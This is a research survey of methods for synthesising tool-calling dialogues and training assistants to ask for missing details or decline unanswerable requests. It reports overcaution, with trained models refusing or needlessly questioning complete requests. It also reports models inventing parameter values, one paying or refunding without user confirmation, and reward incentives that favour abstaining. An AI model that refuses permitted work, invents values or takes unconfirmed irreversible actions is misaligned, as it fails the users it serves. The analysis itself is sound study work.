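The first five categories share a pipeline, which picks a passage at random and gives a language model the definition of a category with several examples. The model writes a request and explains why it fits the definition. The model then verifies the request and the explanation using a separate prompt for each category, and only requests that pass join the dataset. The verification prompt for underspecified requests is strict and includes a question about the number of paintings in the Louvre as an example to reject, because there is probably only one Louvre.

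An explanation can make a poor example look sound. The explanation published with the Beijing question is that 22 million people could not walk over 1,000 kilometres in a single day. But the question doesn't mention a day. It asks how long the walk would take, which a model could reasonably estimate.

Out-of-database requests need a different method, because no definition can tell a generator what a particular collection lacks. Peng and colleagues look for information that is probably too new to be there:

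1. A model extracts key phrases from the collection.
2. A program searches for the latest news articles about them.
3. A model writes a question and answer from each article.
4. The system retrieves the six passages in the original collection that are most similar to the question, and a model tries to answer from them.
5. If its answer doesn't match the one from the article, the question counts as out-of-database.

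This comes closer to proof than asking a model whether the documents are sufficient, because the correct answer is known and the check looks for it. But the check covers only six passages, so if the search misses the right one or the model misreads it, an answerable question is labelled unanswerable.

Three authors reviewed 100 generated requests from each of two collections and judged that 92% fitted their category. On one of these collections, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of out-of-database requests but only 17% of underspecified ones. New facts may therefore give a fairly reliable answer key but not very difficult examples.

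Peng and colleagues built their pipelines to evaluate systems, whereas *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a method for training a model to abstain when the retrieved evidence is insufficient. Abstaining is an easier way to get reward than answering correctly from messy evidence, so the model may learn to abstain whenever the passages look messy. To counter this, the method takes questions with sufficient evidence and adds irrelevant or loosely related passages. The original evidence is still there, so the model should still answer, and no one has to search the collection to confirm that the question is answerable.

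## How are whole dialogues generated, and who plays the user?

Most of the examples described so far end with the assistant's first reply, but a real booking often takes more turns. If the user writes "Book the Anchor" and the assistant asks for the date and party size, the user may answer only "14 March". The assistant then has to use that date, recognise that the party size is still missing, ask only for that, and call the tool once it has all three values. A model trained only on first replies gets no practice using the answers to its questions.

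*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the mistakes that assistants make in tool-using dialogues into eight types, including two opposite errors. The assistant may call a tool before it has all the information it needs (premature invocation), or delay the call once it has everything (hesitation). Training dialogues therefore have to show a model when to ask for more information and when to stop asking and call the tool.

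### One writer or two

One language model can write both sides of a dialogue, as Crouse and colleagues' generator did for the clarifying exchange. But that model has access to what the user will reveal, so the assistant's questions may be ones that only an assistant with that information would ask. Alternatively, one model can play the assistant while another plays a simulated user, which has the missing details and reveals them when asked.

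In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both on writing tasks from professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format of each document. An assistant could ask a simulated user up to five questions about the hidden details. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and an LLM judge scored it against a checklist.

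The assistants got slightly worse when fine-tuned on conversations that one model had written while able to see the hidden text. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.51 to 0.47, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 0.50 to 0.46. When Huang and colleagues instead trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, in live conversation with the simulated user, it scored 0.65. Both the training method and the source of the dialogues changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

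### How DiaFORGE builds a dialogue

DiaFORGE, a method from the business software company SAP, uses a simulated user to produce dialogues for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber designed it for two problems they saw in the company's logs: requests that lack required values, and requests that fit several similar tools (*Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky*, 2025). For instance, a manager who wants to approve "any outstanding training requests" might need a tool for internal requests, one for external requests, or one for both.

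Preparation for each dialogue has four steps:

1. A program picks a seed tool from the company's catalogue.
2. It chooses a suitable persona from about 12,000 descriptions of business users, and a language model writes a goal for that person.
3. The program finds the five tools whose descriptions are most similar to the seed tool's.
4. A language model makes up a realistic value for each of the seed tool's required parameters.

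Two models then hold the conversation, which has two phases. In the first, the assistant must find the right tool, the seed. The simulated user is told which tool that is and also sees five similar ones, so it can open with a request vague enough to fit several of them. It reveals little until the assistant asks. The assistant sees all six tools but isn't told which is the seed. If it picks the wrong one, the program discards the dialogue.

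If the assistant picks the correct tool, the program deletes the message containing that choice and starts the second phase. The assistant must then collect the required values, and the simulated user supplies the ones it asks for. The main text describes an assistant that never knows which tool is correct, but according to the appendix, the program gives it the correct tool for this phase. The finished dialogue reads as if the assistant had worked everything out itself.

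In one published example, a logistics manager wants help with "different aspects of our transport processes". The assistant asks which aspect, and the manager asks to review the actions taken during transport. The assistant then asks for a node ID and a transport request ID, receives both numbers, and calls the tool.

The conversation stops when the assistant makes a correct call with exactly the prepared values, or when it reaches a maximum length. Programs check the format, the tool and the arguments. Language models check that the dialogue is relevant to the tool and that both speakers kept to their roles. A dialogue that fails any check is rejected entirely. No check specifically tests whether each question was necessary, so a dialogue in which the assistant asks for a value the user has already given might still pass.

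The last step cuts each dialogue into one training example per assistant turn. The example contains the conversation up to that point, and the model learns to produce only the assistant's next turn, including its private reasoning. A booking dialogue would give three examples:

| Conversation so far | What the model learns to do next |
|---|---|
| The user wants to book the Anchor | Ask for the date and party size |
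| The user has added the date | Ask for the party size |
| The user has added the party size | Call `book_table` |

The 5,000 finished dialogues yielded 13,649 examples, an average of about 2.7 each. Most dialogues needed two turns to settle on a tool and one to collect the values.

### What the trained models could do

Hathidara and colleagues tested the models on 119 tools from parts of the business that were absent from the training data. A model succeeded if its first tool call used the right tool with exactly the right values.

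Hathidara and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the static version, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so a model that asks an unexpected question gets a reply that doesn't answer it. In the dynamic version, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. The table shows accuracy before and after training, and how often a dynamic conversation ended without any tool call. They did not train GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but tested each with an optimised prompt and with its built-in tool calling.

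| Model | Static accuracy | Dynamic accuracy | No tool call (dynamic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% → 53% | 24% → 81% | 58% → 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% → 68% | 37% → 86% | 57% → 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% → 77% | 21% → 89% | 79% → 3% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 60% → 82% | 72% → 89% | 8% → 3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, built-in | 61% | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 15% | 39% | 55% |
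| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, built-in | 42% | 40% | 3% |

Llama 3.3 70B also improved greatly, from 11% to either 79% or 71% in the dynamic test. The paper gives both figures.

These gains are large, but they come only partly from learning to ask. Before training, Gemma 3 27B never called a wrong tool in the dynamic test. It failed because 79% of its conversations ended with no tool call, so it mainly learned to complete the task. The measure doesn't show whether, in those conversations, the model kept asking questions or wrote calls in the wrong format.

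Llama 3.3 70B, using its built-in tool calling and no further training, had the opposite problem. It chose the right tool in 77% of the dynamic conversations but got the whole call right in only 30%. It nearly always filled in the right parameters, so the errors were in the values, as would be expected if the model made them up instead of asking the user.

Hathidara and colleagues also retrained Gemma 3 27B on versions of the data each missing one component. Dynamic accuracy fell from 89% to 56% without the checks on finished dialogues, to 63% without the similar tools, and to 77% without the private reasoning. The similar tools matter a lot for this test, even though only 29.2% of its cases include a tool close enough to count as a near-duplicate by the paper's threshold.

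### How independent is the test?

If the same simulated user produced the training data and ran the dynamic test, a trained model could do well by learning that user's habits. The paper gives two accounts of whether the user was the same. The main text describes putting the trained model into the original dialogue generator and leaving the simulated user unchanged. But the appendix describes a verbose, often ambiguous user in the training data and a separate prompt for short, command-like messages in the test.

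Assuming the appendix is the more exact account, the test used tools and a user style that were not in the training conversations. Hathidara and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with three other models, and the trained Nemotron model's accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 89.0%.

The user's behaviour did not change between training and testing. In both, the simulated user opens vaguely, knows the exact value of every required parameter, and answers what the assistant asks. The test prompt also tells it to be truthful and never to end the conversation. Using a different model to play the user does not create a different kind of user if the instructions stay the same. The results show that training prepares a model for new tools and shorter messages, but they do not show whether it prepares a model for people who behave differently.

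BFCL's multi-turn dialogues, a test from outside the company, showed no improvement. Gemma 3 27B scored 15.00% before training and 14.88% after with built-in tool calling, and 14.88% before and 15.00% after with a prompt. Hathidara and colleagues present this as evidence that the training did no harm, because they regard BFCL's requests as fully specified. But a quarter of the dialogues are in a category with missing parameters, so a general skill at asking for missing information should have raised the score at least slightly. The paper reports only the combined score, which could hide a small gain in that category.

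### A value the assistant can find for itself

Each DiaFORGE dialogue ends in one call to one tool, and the user supplies every value it needs. This keeps the answer key simple, but it could teach a model to ask the user for information it should look up.

Suppose the restaurant assistant has `cancel_booking`, which requires a booking number, and `find_booking`, which returns the number for a given restaurant and date. The user writes, "Cancel my table at the Anchor on 14 March." The message doesn't include the booking number, but the assistant should look it up with `find_booking` rather than ask the user. A generator that treats every unstated required parameter as missing would wrongly label this request "ask for the booking number".

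The earlier definition of a missing value needs one more term to cover such cases. Let *o* be the results that the assistant has received, or could get, from its tools. Asking for the parameter *r* is right only if

*r* ∉ *K*(*q′*, *h*, *d*, *o*)

so the assistant can't work out the value from the request, the earlier dialogue, the defaults or the tools.

*ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) accounts for tool results by planning the whole dialogue before any model writes a line of it. It starts with invented tools that feed into one another and a sequence of calls that serves some goal. For each part of the sequence, a program lists the parameters and crosses out those that an earlier tool's output can fill. It then randomly picks some of the remaining parameters for the assistant to ask about, and the user is to state the rest at the start. In the cancellation example,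 the program would cross out the booking number, so the plan could never include a question about it.

The models that write the dialogue don't always follow the plan. In the paper's main example, the user is supposed to give an ID number first and describe a problem only when asked. In the finished dialogue, the user opens with a long description of a login problem, and the assistant asks for the ID instead. That is the right question, because the planned one would have asked for something the user had just explained.

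The same dialogue also includes an unsupported value. The assistant creates a ticket with high urgency but later searches for it with medium urgency. A language model simulates the tools, and it returns the ticket anyway.

Khandelwal and colleagues checked 200 dialogues from their own dataset and 200 from each of two earlier ones, ToolDial and ToolFlow, for invented content. They found no errors in 80% of their own dialogues, 46.5% of ToolDial's and 16.5% of ToolFlow's. But the errors in the other 20% of their dialogues were all wrong parameter values, the type of error that matters most here, and only 4.5% of ToolDial's dialogues had those. The paper's only example is a copying error, in which $201.40 became 20140, so it is unclear how many of the wrong values were invented.

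### Recording where every value comes from

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *SAP* and record the source, or provenance, of every argument in every tool call. The name stands for "State-Guided Data Synthesis with Argument Provenance" and is unrelated to the company behind DiaFORGE. Restaurant bookings can illustrate the four main sources.

| Source of the value | Example | If the user's latest message omits it |
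|---|---|---|
| Data already in the system | The number of an existing booking | Look it up, if a tool can |
| The result of an earlier call | A booking number from `find_booking` | Reuse it |
| An earlier message from the user | A date the user gave two messages ago | Reuse it |
| New information from the user | The party size for a new booking | Ask |

A fifth label marks cases in which the planned source turned out to be unusable and the generator had to find a replacement.

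One model drafts the course of the dialogue, with the tools for each turn and a source for each required argument. A second model fills in the values. Working software runs each call immediately, so the model can retry a failed call without restarting the dialogue. A third model writes the messages only after the calls have worked. Each dialogue costs about $0.49 to generate, and the published set has roughly 9,000.

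To make an under-specified request, a program takes a working dialogue and picks a value that the user is introducing for the first time (the last row of the table). It replaces the value with a vague phrase, such as "that file" for "report.pdf", and removes the tool call from that turn. The assistant asks which file, the user answers in an added turn, and the call follows. The program then runs the new dialogue and keeps it only if its outcome matches the original's.

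Choosing only new information prevents more false labels than ToolWeave's rule about earlier tool outputs. The assistant won't learn to ask for a date the user mentioned two messages ago, or for data it could look up.

Tian and colleagues also use phrases like "that file" in ordinary turns, where the file's name appeared earlier and the assistant should act. A model trained on this data can't rely on the phrase alone to decide whether to ask for clarification. It has to check whether the earlier conversation identifies the file.

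The final run shows that the dialogue works once the user has supplied the value, but it doesn't prove that the assistant needed to ask. The assistant might have been able to work the value out from what the user had already said. For example, if a user planning a weekend in Paris asks to change some pounds, the currency they want counts as new information under these rules, but most people would assume euros.

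### Did the models learn to ask?

Training on data from ToolWeave or from Tian and colleagues improved models' scores on BFCL dialogues with a missing parameter. Training on 3,200 ToolWeave dialogues raised Llama 3.1 8B from 8.5% to 18.5% and the 70B version from 10.5% to 37.0%. Tian and colleagues' data raised Qwen3-4B from 15.5% to 24.5%.

Another experiment by Tian and colleagues suggests that most of the gain came from ordinary dialogues, in which nothing had been deliberately left out, rather than from the clarification turns. They trained the same model on an equal amount of data without the dialogues that withhold a value or a tool, and it still scored 22.5%, which accounts for seven of the nine points. BFCL gives credit only if a model gets every step of a dialogue right, as Khandelwal and colleagues note, so a model that makes fewer mistakes in its tool calls will also score higher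 on dialogues that require a question.

The same explanation could account for much of ToolWeave's improvement, since Llama 3.1 8B's score also rose from 11.0% to 28.0% on dialogues with nothing missing. Tian and colleagues generated their dialogues with BFCL's own tools and software, although not its test questions, so their model had already trained in the test environment.

### What a cooperative user can't teach

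The simulated users in these methods may withhold a value at first, but they always know it and supply it when asked. The assistant is therefore penalised almost not at all for asking questions. DiaFORGE's accuracy measure doesn't count questions, so a model that asks for the date twice can score as well as one that asks once. Huang and colleagues gave full reward for any question whose answer drew on the hidden text and deducted nothing for the user's time. Someone trying to book a table may give up after the third question, but the training dialogues don't include users who do this.

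*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. DiaFORGE's instruction to open vaguely should reduce how much the simulated user gives away at the start, but nothing in its design makes the user object.

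Which model plays the user can also change the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the success rate of the same GPT-4o assistant differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4.5 played the customer. The difference in DiaFORGE's test was under 3 points, probably because its user has exact values to give and strict instructions for giving them. Both studies tested assistants, so they don't measure how much a cooperative user harms training.

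One remedy is to make the simulated user more difficult. The users in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) request services that the assistant can't provide, digress to topics that interest them, or send unfinished messages. These habits would give an assistant practice in asking again and declining part of a request. However, the simulator must still convey all the information in the user's goal, so the user always has an answer to give.

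Requests that stay impossible are rare in this data too. If DiaFORGE's search doesn't return the seed tool, the program discards the dialogue and tries again, so the training data never includes a conversation in which no tool fits. Hathidara and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add such dialogues. ToolWeave and the method of Tian and colleagues both include dialogues in which a tool is missing, but the tool appears in the next turn and the assistant completes the task.

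The most important omission may be the user who doesn't know the answer to the assistant's question. Khandelwal and colleagues reprint a ToolDial dialogue in which the user wants the population of an area around a city. When the assistant asks for the coordinates, the user doesn't know them. The assistant then asks for the city's name, which it calls the "namePrefixDefaultLangResults", and gets the coordinates from another tool.

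Khandelwal and colleagues include the dialogue as an example of poor data, and no assistant should ask a question in those words. But it shows a useful way to recover when the user can't help. If there had been no tool for finding coordinates, the assistant would have had to recognise that the under-specified request had become unanswerable and stop asking.

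## What do models learn from this data, and do they start asking or refusing too much?

Models trained on these examples ask and decline far more often when they should, but most also do so more often when a request is complete and can be fulfilled. For example, a user who types "Book the Anchor for four on 14 March" may get a needless question (over-asking) or a reply that the assistant can't help (over-refusal). Evaluating a trained model therefore requires measuring how often it asks or declines both when it should and when it shouldn't.

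### What each method teaches about a mistake

For the request "Book the Anchor on 14 March", let *r*⁺ be the right reply, "For how many people?", and *r*⁻ a call to `book_table` with an invented party size.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees only the right reply, and training minimises

−log *p*(*r*⁺)

where *p*(*r*⁺) is the probability that the model gives to that reply. The invented call never appears. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. As *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) points out, nothing in this objective stops a closely related wrong reply from becoming more likely too.

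Preference optimisation uses both replies. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β[log(*p*(*r*⁺)/*p*₀(*r*⁺)) − log(*p*(*r*⁻)/*p*₀(*r*⁻))])

Here *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens, so training directly teaches the model to ask rather than invent a party size.

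In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from replies it writes itself. If it invents a party size in every attempt at the booking request, all the attempts get the same score, and the model can't learn from those scores that asking a question would have scored higher.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* compared fine-tuning and DPO, with the same data and training budget, for teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the better of two legal answers. On one test, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 56.8% to 60.3% and DPO raised it to 72.7%. On another, fine-tuning scored 58.3% and DPO scored 91.7%. But the tests measured only whether the model gave the better answer a higher probability, not what it would write, and DPO trains almost exactly that preference.

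Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found no such benefit when the model had to carry out tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an office assistant, then trained it for another 300 steps on pairs of good and bad actions. In some pairs, the bad action was acting on a guessed value instead of asking. DPO and two methods that suppress the bad action did no better than a control that only continued fine-tuning. Every version scored 0% on tasks where two contacts had the same first name and the assistant had to ask which one the user meant.

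A higher refusal rate can also include replies that both refuse and answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares training methods on questions that an image can't settle. In one test condition, fine-tuning raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, but for one small model 31% of the replies mixed a refusal with an answer. DPO produced refusal rates from 31% to 89%, depending on the model.

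### When2Call's 4B and 8B models

Ross and colleagues compared imitation and preference training on two models from Nvidia, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 4B and 8B. They made three versions of each:

- The baseline learned from public tool-calling data, balanced between single calls, multiple calls and answers based on a tool's results.
- The fine-tuned version also learned from When2Call examples. The best blend had two examples with a tool call for every one in which the assistant asks or declines.
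- The preference-trained version started with the baseline's data, then learned from pairs of replies by reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO.

Half of the preference data paired a chosen reply that showed the correct behaviour with a rejected reply that Ross and colleagues drew at random from the other three behaviours. The other half paired a correct tool call with a damaged copy that lacked a required parameter, had a wrong value, or left out one of several calls. Ross and colleagues added the damaged calls so that the model wouldn't get worse at calling tools.

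| Model | When2Call F1 (maximum 75) | Chose a tool call with no tools offered | BFCL Live, correct calls | BFCL Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 29.7 | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B fine-tuned | 48.1 | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B preference-trained | 51.0 | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B baseline | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B fine-tuned | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B preference-trained | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

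For each behaviour, F1 combines how often the model is right when it chooses that behaviour with how often it chooses that behaviour when it should. Ross and colleagues average F1 over four behaviours, but a direct answer is never correct in When2Call, so it always contributes 0 and makes the average look lower than it should. Averaged over the other three, the 8B preference-trained model scores about 70.

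Their published counts for the 8B models show where the gains came from and what got worse as a result. The table leaves out direct answers, which make up the rest of each group.

| Request | Model's choice | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Tool call (right) | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Complete | Follow-up question | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| Complete | "Unable to answer" | under 1% | under 1% | 11% |
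| Missing a detail | Follow-up question (right) | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Missing a detail | Tool call with an invented value | 69% | 27% | 24% |
| Missing a detail | "Unable to answer" | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Unanswerable | "Unable to answer" (right) | 17% | 40% | 66% |
| Unanswerable | Follow-up question | 28% | 29% | 19% |
| Unanswerable | Tool call | 41% | 22% | 8% |

When details were missing, fine-tuning cut invented values from 69% to 27%, and preference training got only slightly lower, to 24%. The preference-trained model was much better at declining unanswerable requests, but it also refused 11% of complete requests and 10% of those that were only missing a detail. The fine-tuned model almost never made those mistakes. It asked for clarification too often instead, which at least lets the user continue.

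The preference-trained model also saw different data, including the damaged calls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The multiple-choice format may also favour that model. The test counts the reply the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so preference training again adjusts nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

That seems not to explain its lead, though. Ross and colleagues also had the models write their own replies to 300 of the requests, which GPT-4 Turbo then sorted into the four behaviours. The fine-tuned 8B model scored 57.1 and the preference-trained one 66.1, a wider gap than in the multiple-choice test. (The scores for other models in this version are too high to include the zero for direct answers, so these figures aren't comparable with the first table.)

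### Did the preference-trained model stop calling tools?

The 8B preference-trained model chose the tool call for 77% of complete requests, down from 97%. Yet its score on BFCL Live, an outside test of tool calling, stayed at about 62%. The difference is surprising because When2Call took its complete requests unchanged from BFCL Live.

One possible reason they differ is that the model may be less cautious when it writes its own reply. In When2Call, a well-phrased refusal written by Mixtral might get a higher probability than the tool call, even if the model being tested would never have written that refusal.

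Alternatively, the model may call tools less often but more accurately. A call counts as correct on BFCL Live only if it uses the right tool with the right values. If the When2Call rates held there, about 64% of the baseline's calls would have been right (62.2 out of 97.4), while about 82% of the preference-trained model's calls would have been (62.5 out of 76.6). The damaged calls in its training data could have produced some improvement, but a gain that large would be surprising. The requests on which it stopped calling tools might also be ones the baseline got wrong.

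The score was unchanged, so the extra caution didn't reduce the number of correct calls on that test. But users with complete requests may still get a tool call less often than before, because a refusal and a wrong call both score zero. The number of BFCL Live replies with no tool call would show whether they do, but Ross and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

The smaller model's BFCL Live score fell by 6.2 points after fine-tuning and by 3.9 after preference training. When Ross and colleagues added requests randomly paired with unrelated tools to its training data, the model again became too reluctant to call tools.

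### How declining spreads to other requests

Refusals can do far more damage when they come from unbalanced public data. Kovalenko and Redchych first trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 examples from their own simulated office and 15,000 from public tool-calling datasets. The model completed 99% of tasks like those in training, but its accuracy on BFCL's hand-written requests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It made no call for 374 of 400 simple requests that each needed one, and in 255 of those 374 it replied that it had no access to the tool it had just been offered.

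They traced this to stock refusals in the public data. Removing 1,751 examples that contained them, and limiting examples with no tool call in the first turn to 5% of each public source, brought accuracy back to 84.8%. These changes also made the model worse at declining. Its score on BFCL requests with irrelevant tools was now 75.0%, compared with 88.8% before any training.

Kovalenko and Redchych then tried to restore this ability with two kinds of synthetic example:

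| Examples added | Declined irrelevant tools on BFCL | Irreversible actions without permission, in 547 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 24 |
| Needed tool removed from the office assistant | 75.0% | 42 |
| Near misses: tools on the same topic that can't do the job | 89.6% | 64 |

Removing the needed tool had no effect on the BFCL score, although the model replied less often to emails that nobody had sent. Near misses fully restored the score, but the model became less cautious about other decisions. In an online shop whose tools were absent from training, it now paid or refunded without asking the user to confirm. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that practice in declining when a tool doesn't fit and calling it when it does weakened the intermediate step of checking with the user.

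The same share of impossible training tasks also affects models differently. When Kovalenko and Redchych made 10% of the office training tasks impossible by removing a tool, Qwen3-4B still made most of its usual tool calls in the shop, where the tools were unfamiliar. Falcon3-3B learned to make almost no calls there, dropping from 6.2 per task to 0.01.

*HobbyLM* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model with 500 million parameters. After training on single tool calls, the model declined 15.3% of requests for which the available tools were irrelevant. When multi-turn dialogues made up 21% of the training data, it declined 90.7%. But it hadn't learned to tell suitable tools from unsuitable ones, so its developers force it to make a call whenever it has tools.

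Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way as imitation. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models by each method on three public datasets. In Glaive, 73% of the examples have no tool call, and in ToolACE, 56% have none. Every example in the third dataset, APIGen, has a call, so it is a good test of whether a model has stopped making calls it should make. The table gives average accuracy on the APIGen test set across the six models.

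| Training data | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Glaive | 64.8% | 76.5% |
| ToolACE | 75.3% | 62.6% |

Each method did harm with one dataset but not the other. Refusals may not explain all of the losses, because over half of the APIGen examples need several calls at once and Glaive has no such examples. An even mixture of the three datasets was the safest choice for both methods, which suggests that the balance of examples matters at least as much as the training method.

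Leaving out all answerable examples is a mistake. In *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026), models that read images learned to decline the parts of a request that they couldn't fulfil. But models trained only on requests with unanswerable parts began to refuse, or answer only partly, when every part was answerable. Adding answerable examples prevented most of this, and reinforcement learning then reduced over-refusal further.

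### Rewarding "I don't know"

With reinforcement learning, developers can specify exactly when a model is rewarded for declining to answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In one version of the training, a language model had altered 10% of the problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

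The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. The table shows how often each model then refused on three sets of unanswerable questions: mathematics problems labelled by people, factual questions such as where all the aliens are, and problems made the same way as the training data. The lower part shows accuracy on solvable problems.

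| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: human-labelled maths | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Refused: factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Refused: synthetic maths | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Correct: GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
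| Correct: MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| Correct: OlympiadBench | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 11% → 9% | 23% → 22% |
| Correct: Minerva | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 19% | 17% → 17% |
| Correct: AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The first figure in each pair is for training with no unanswerable problems, which also reduced refusals. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the human-labelled problems before any reinforcement learning and only 8% after this training.

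For the three larger models, this is a big effect from a small change to the data. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by 2 to 4 points on average across the five tests. The largest drops were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions. Song and colleagues don't report how often the models wrongly refused, so the lost accuracy could come from over-refusal or from worse mathematics.

They also argue that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics carried over to factual questions. The evidence doesn't establish this, because every question in the factual test is unanswerable. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than a mathematics problem would score 100%.

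The reward makes some over-refusal likely. Let *u* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* the probability that the model would solve it if it were answerable. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average, and "I don't know" earns *u*. Refusing therefore pays when

*u* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

On an easy problem with *p* = 0.9, the model should refuse only if *u* is above about 47%. On a hard problem with *p* = 0.1, it should refuse once *u* passes 9%. A wrong refusal is penalised no more than a wrong answer, and the model loses least by refusing a solvable problem when that problem is hard.

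The formula also explains why the mixing ratio matters. If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, *u* is the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. At 10%, always answering is better than always refusing if the model solves more than 11% of the answerable problems. At 50%, always refusing is better for any model that makes mistakes.

Song and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable problems in the training data from 0% to 50%. At 1%, the models still rarely refused. At 50%, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate reached about 95%, but its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost almost no accuracy at any share.

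A 10% share of unanswerable problems is not enough for every model. The 1.5B model learned almost nothing from that share, but with a 30% share it refused about 90% of unanswerable problems and lost little accuracy. One plausible reason is that the model rarely wrote "I don't know" at first, so training had few successes to reinforce until unanswerable problems became more common.

### Penalising needless refusals

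In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Zhai, Liang and Kang added a penalty for refusing too much and a reward for identifying what was missing. They first trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct to imitate 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from Song and colleagues' dataset, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

| Problem | Model's reply | Reward |
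|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any other answer | 0 |

(A further point for following the required format applies to both kinds of problem.) A small language model compares the explanation with a reference.

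The penalty changes the calculation considerably. Even if the model is sure to explain a refusal correctly, refusing now pays only when

*u* > (1 + *p*)/(2 + *p*)

For the hard problem with *p* = 0.1, the threshold rises from 9% to 52%, so the model has to rate the problem as more likely unanswerable than not.

Zhai and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
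|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Imitation on a larger set | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Both, with the penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
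| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The model refused over a third of the answerable questions without the penalty and about a fifth with it. Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to refuse, but the model seldom found an explanation that earned the extra reward. Imitation supplied examples of good explanations, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to give such explanations more often.

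Zhai and colleagues describe the rise in false refusals as modest because the original model already refused 18.8% of answerable questions. The rise is much larger compared with the model trained without unanswerable problems, from 0.5% to 20.4%, and correct answers fall by about 10 points. If the two models are otherwise equally capable, roughly half of the extra refusals were on questions the model would have got right.

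Reinforcement learning also may not have given the best balance, as Zhai and colleagues conclude it did. The model trained by imitation on the larger set refused 10 points more of the unanswerable questions and only 4 points more of the answerable ones, though it also answered fewer of the answerable ones correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a needless refusal does compared with an invented answer. These test questions also came from the same sources as the imitation data. On Abstain-QA, a test drawn from other sources, the final model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, a much smaller gain than on the original test.

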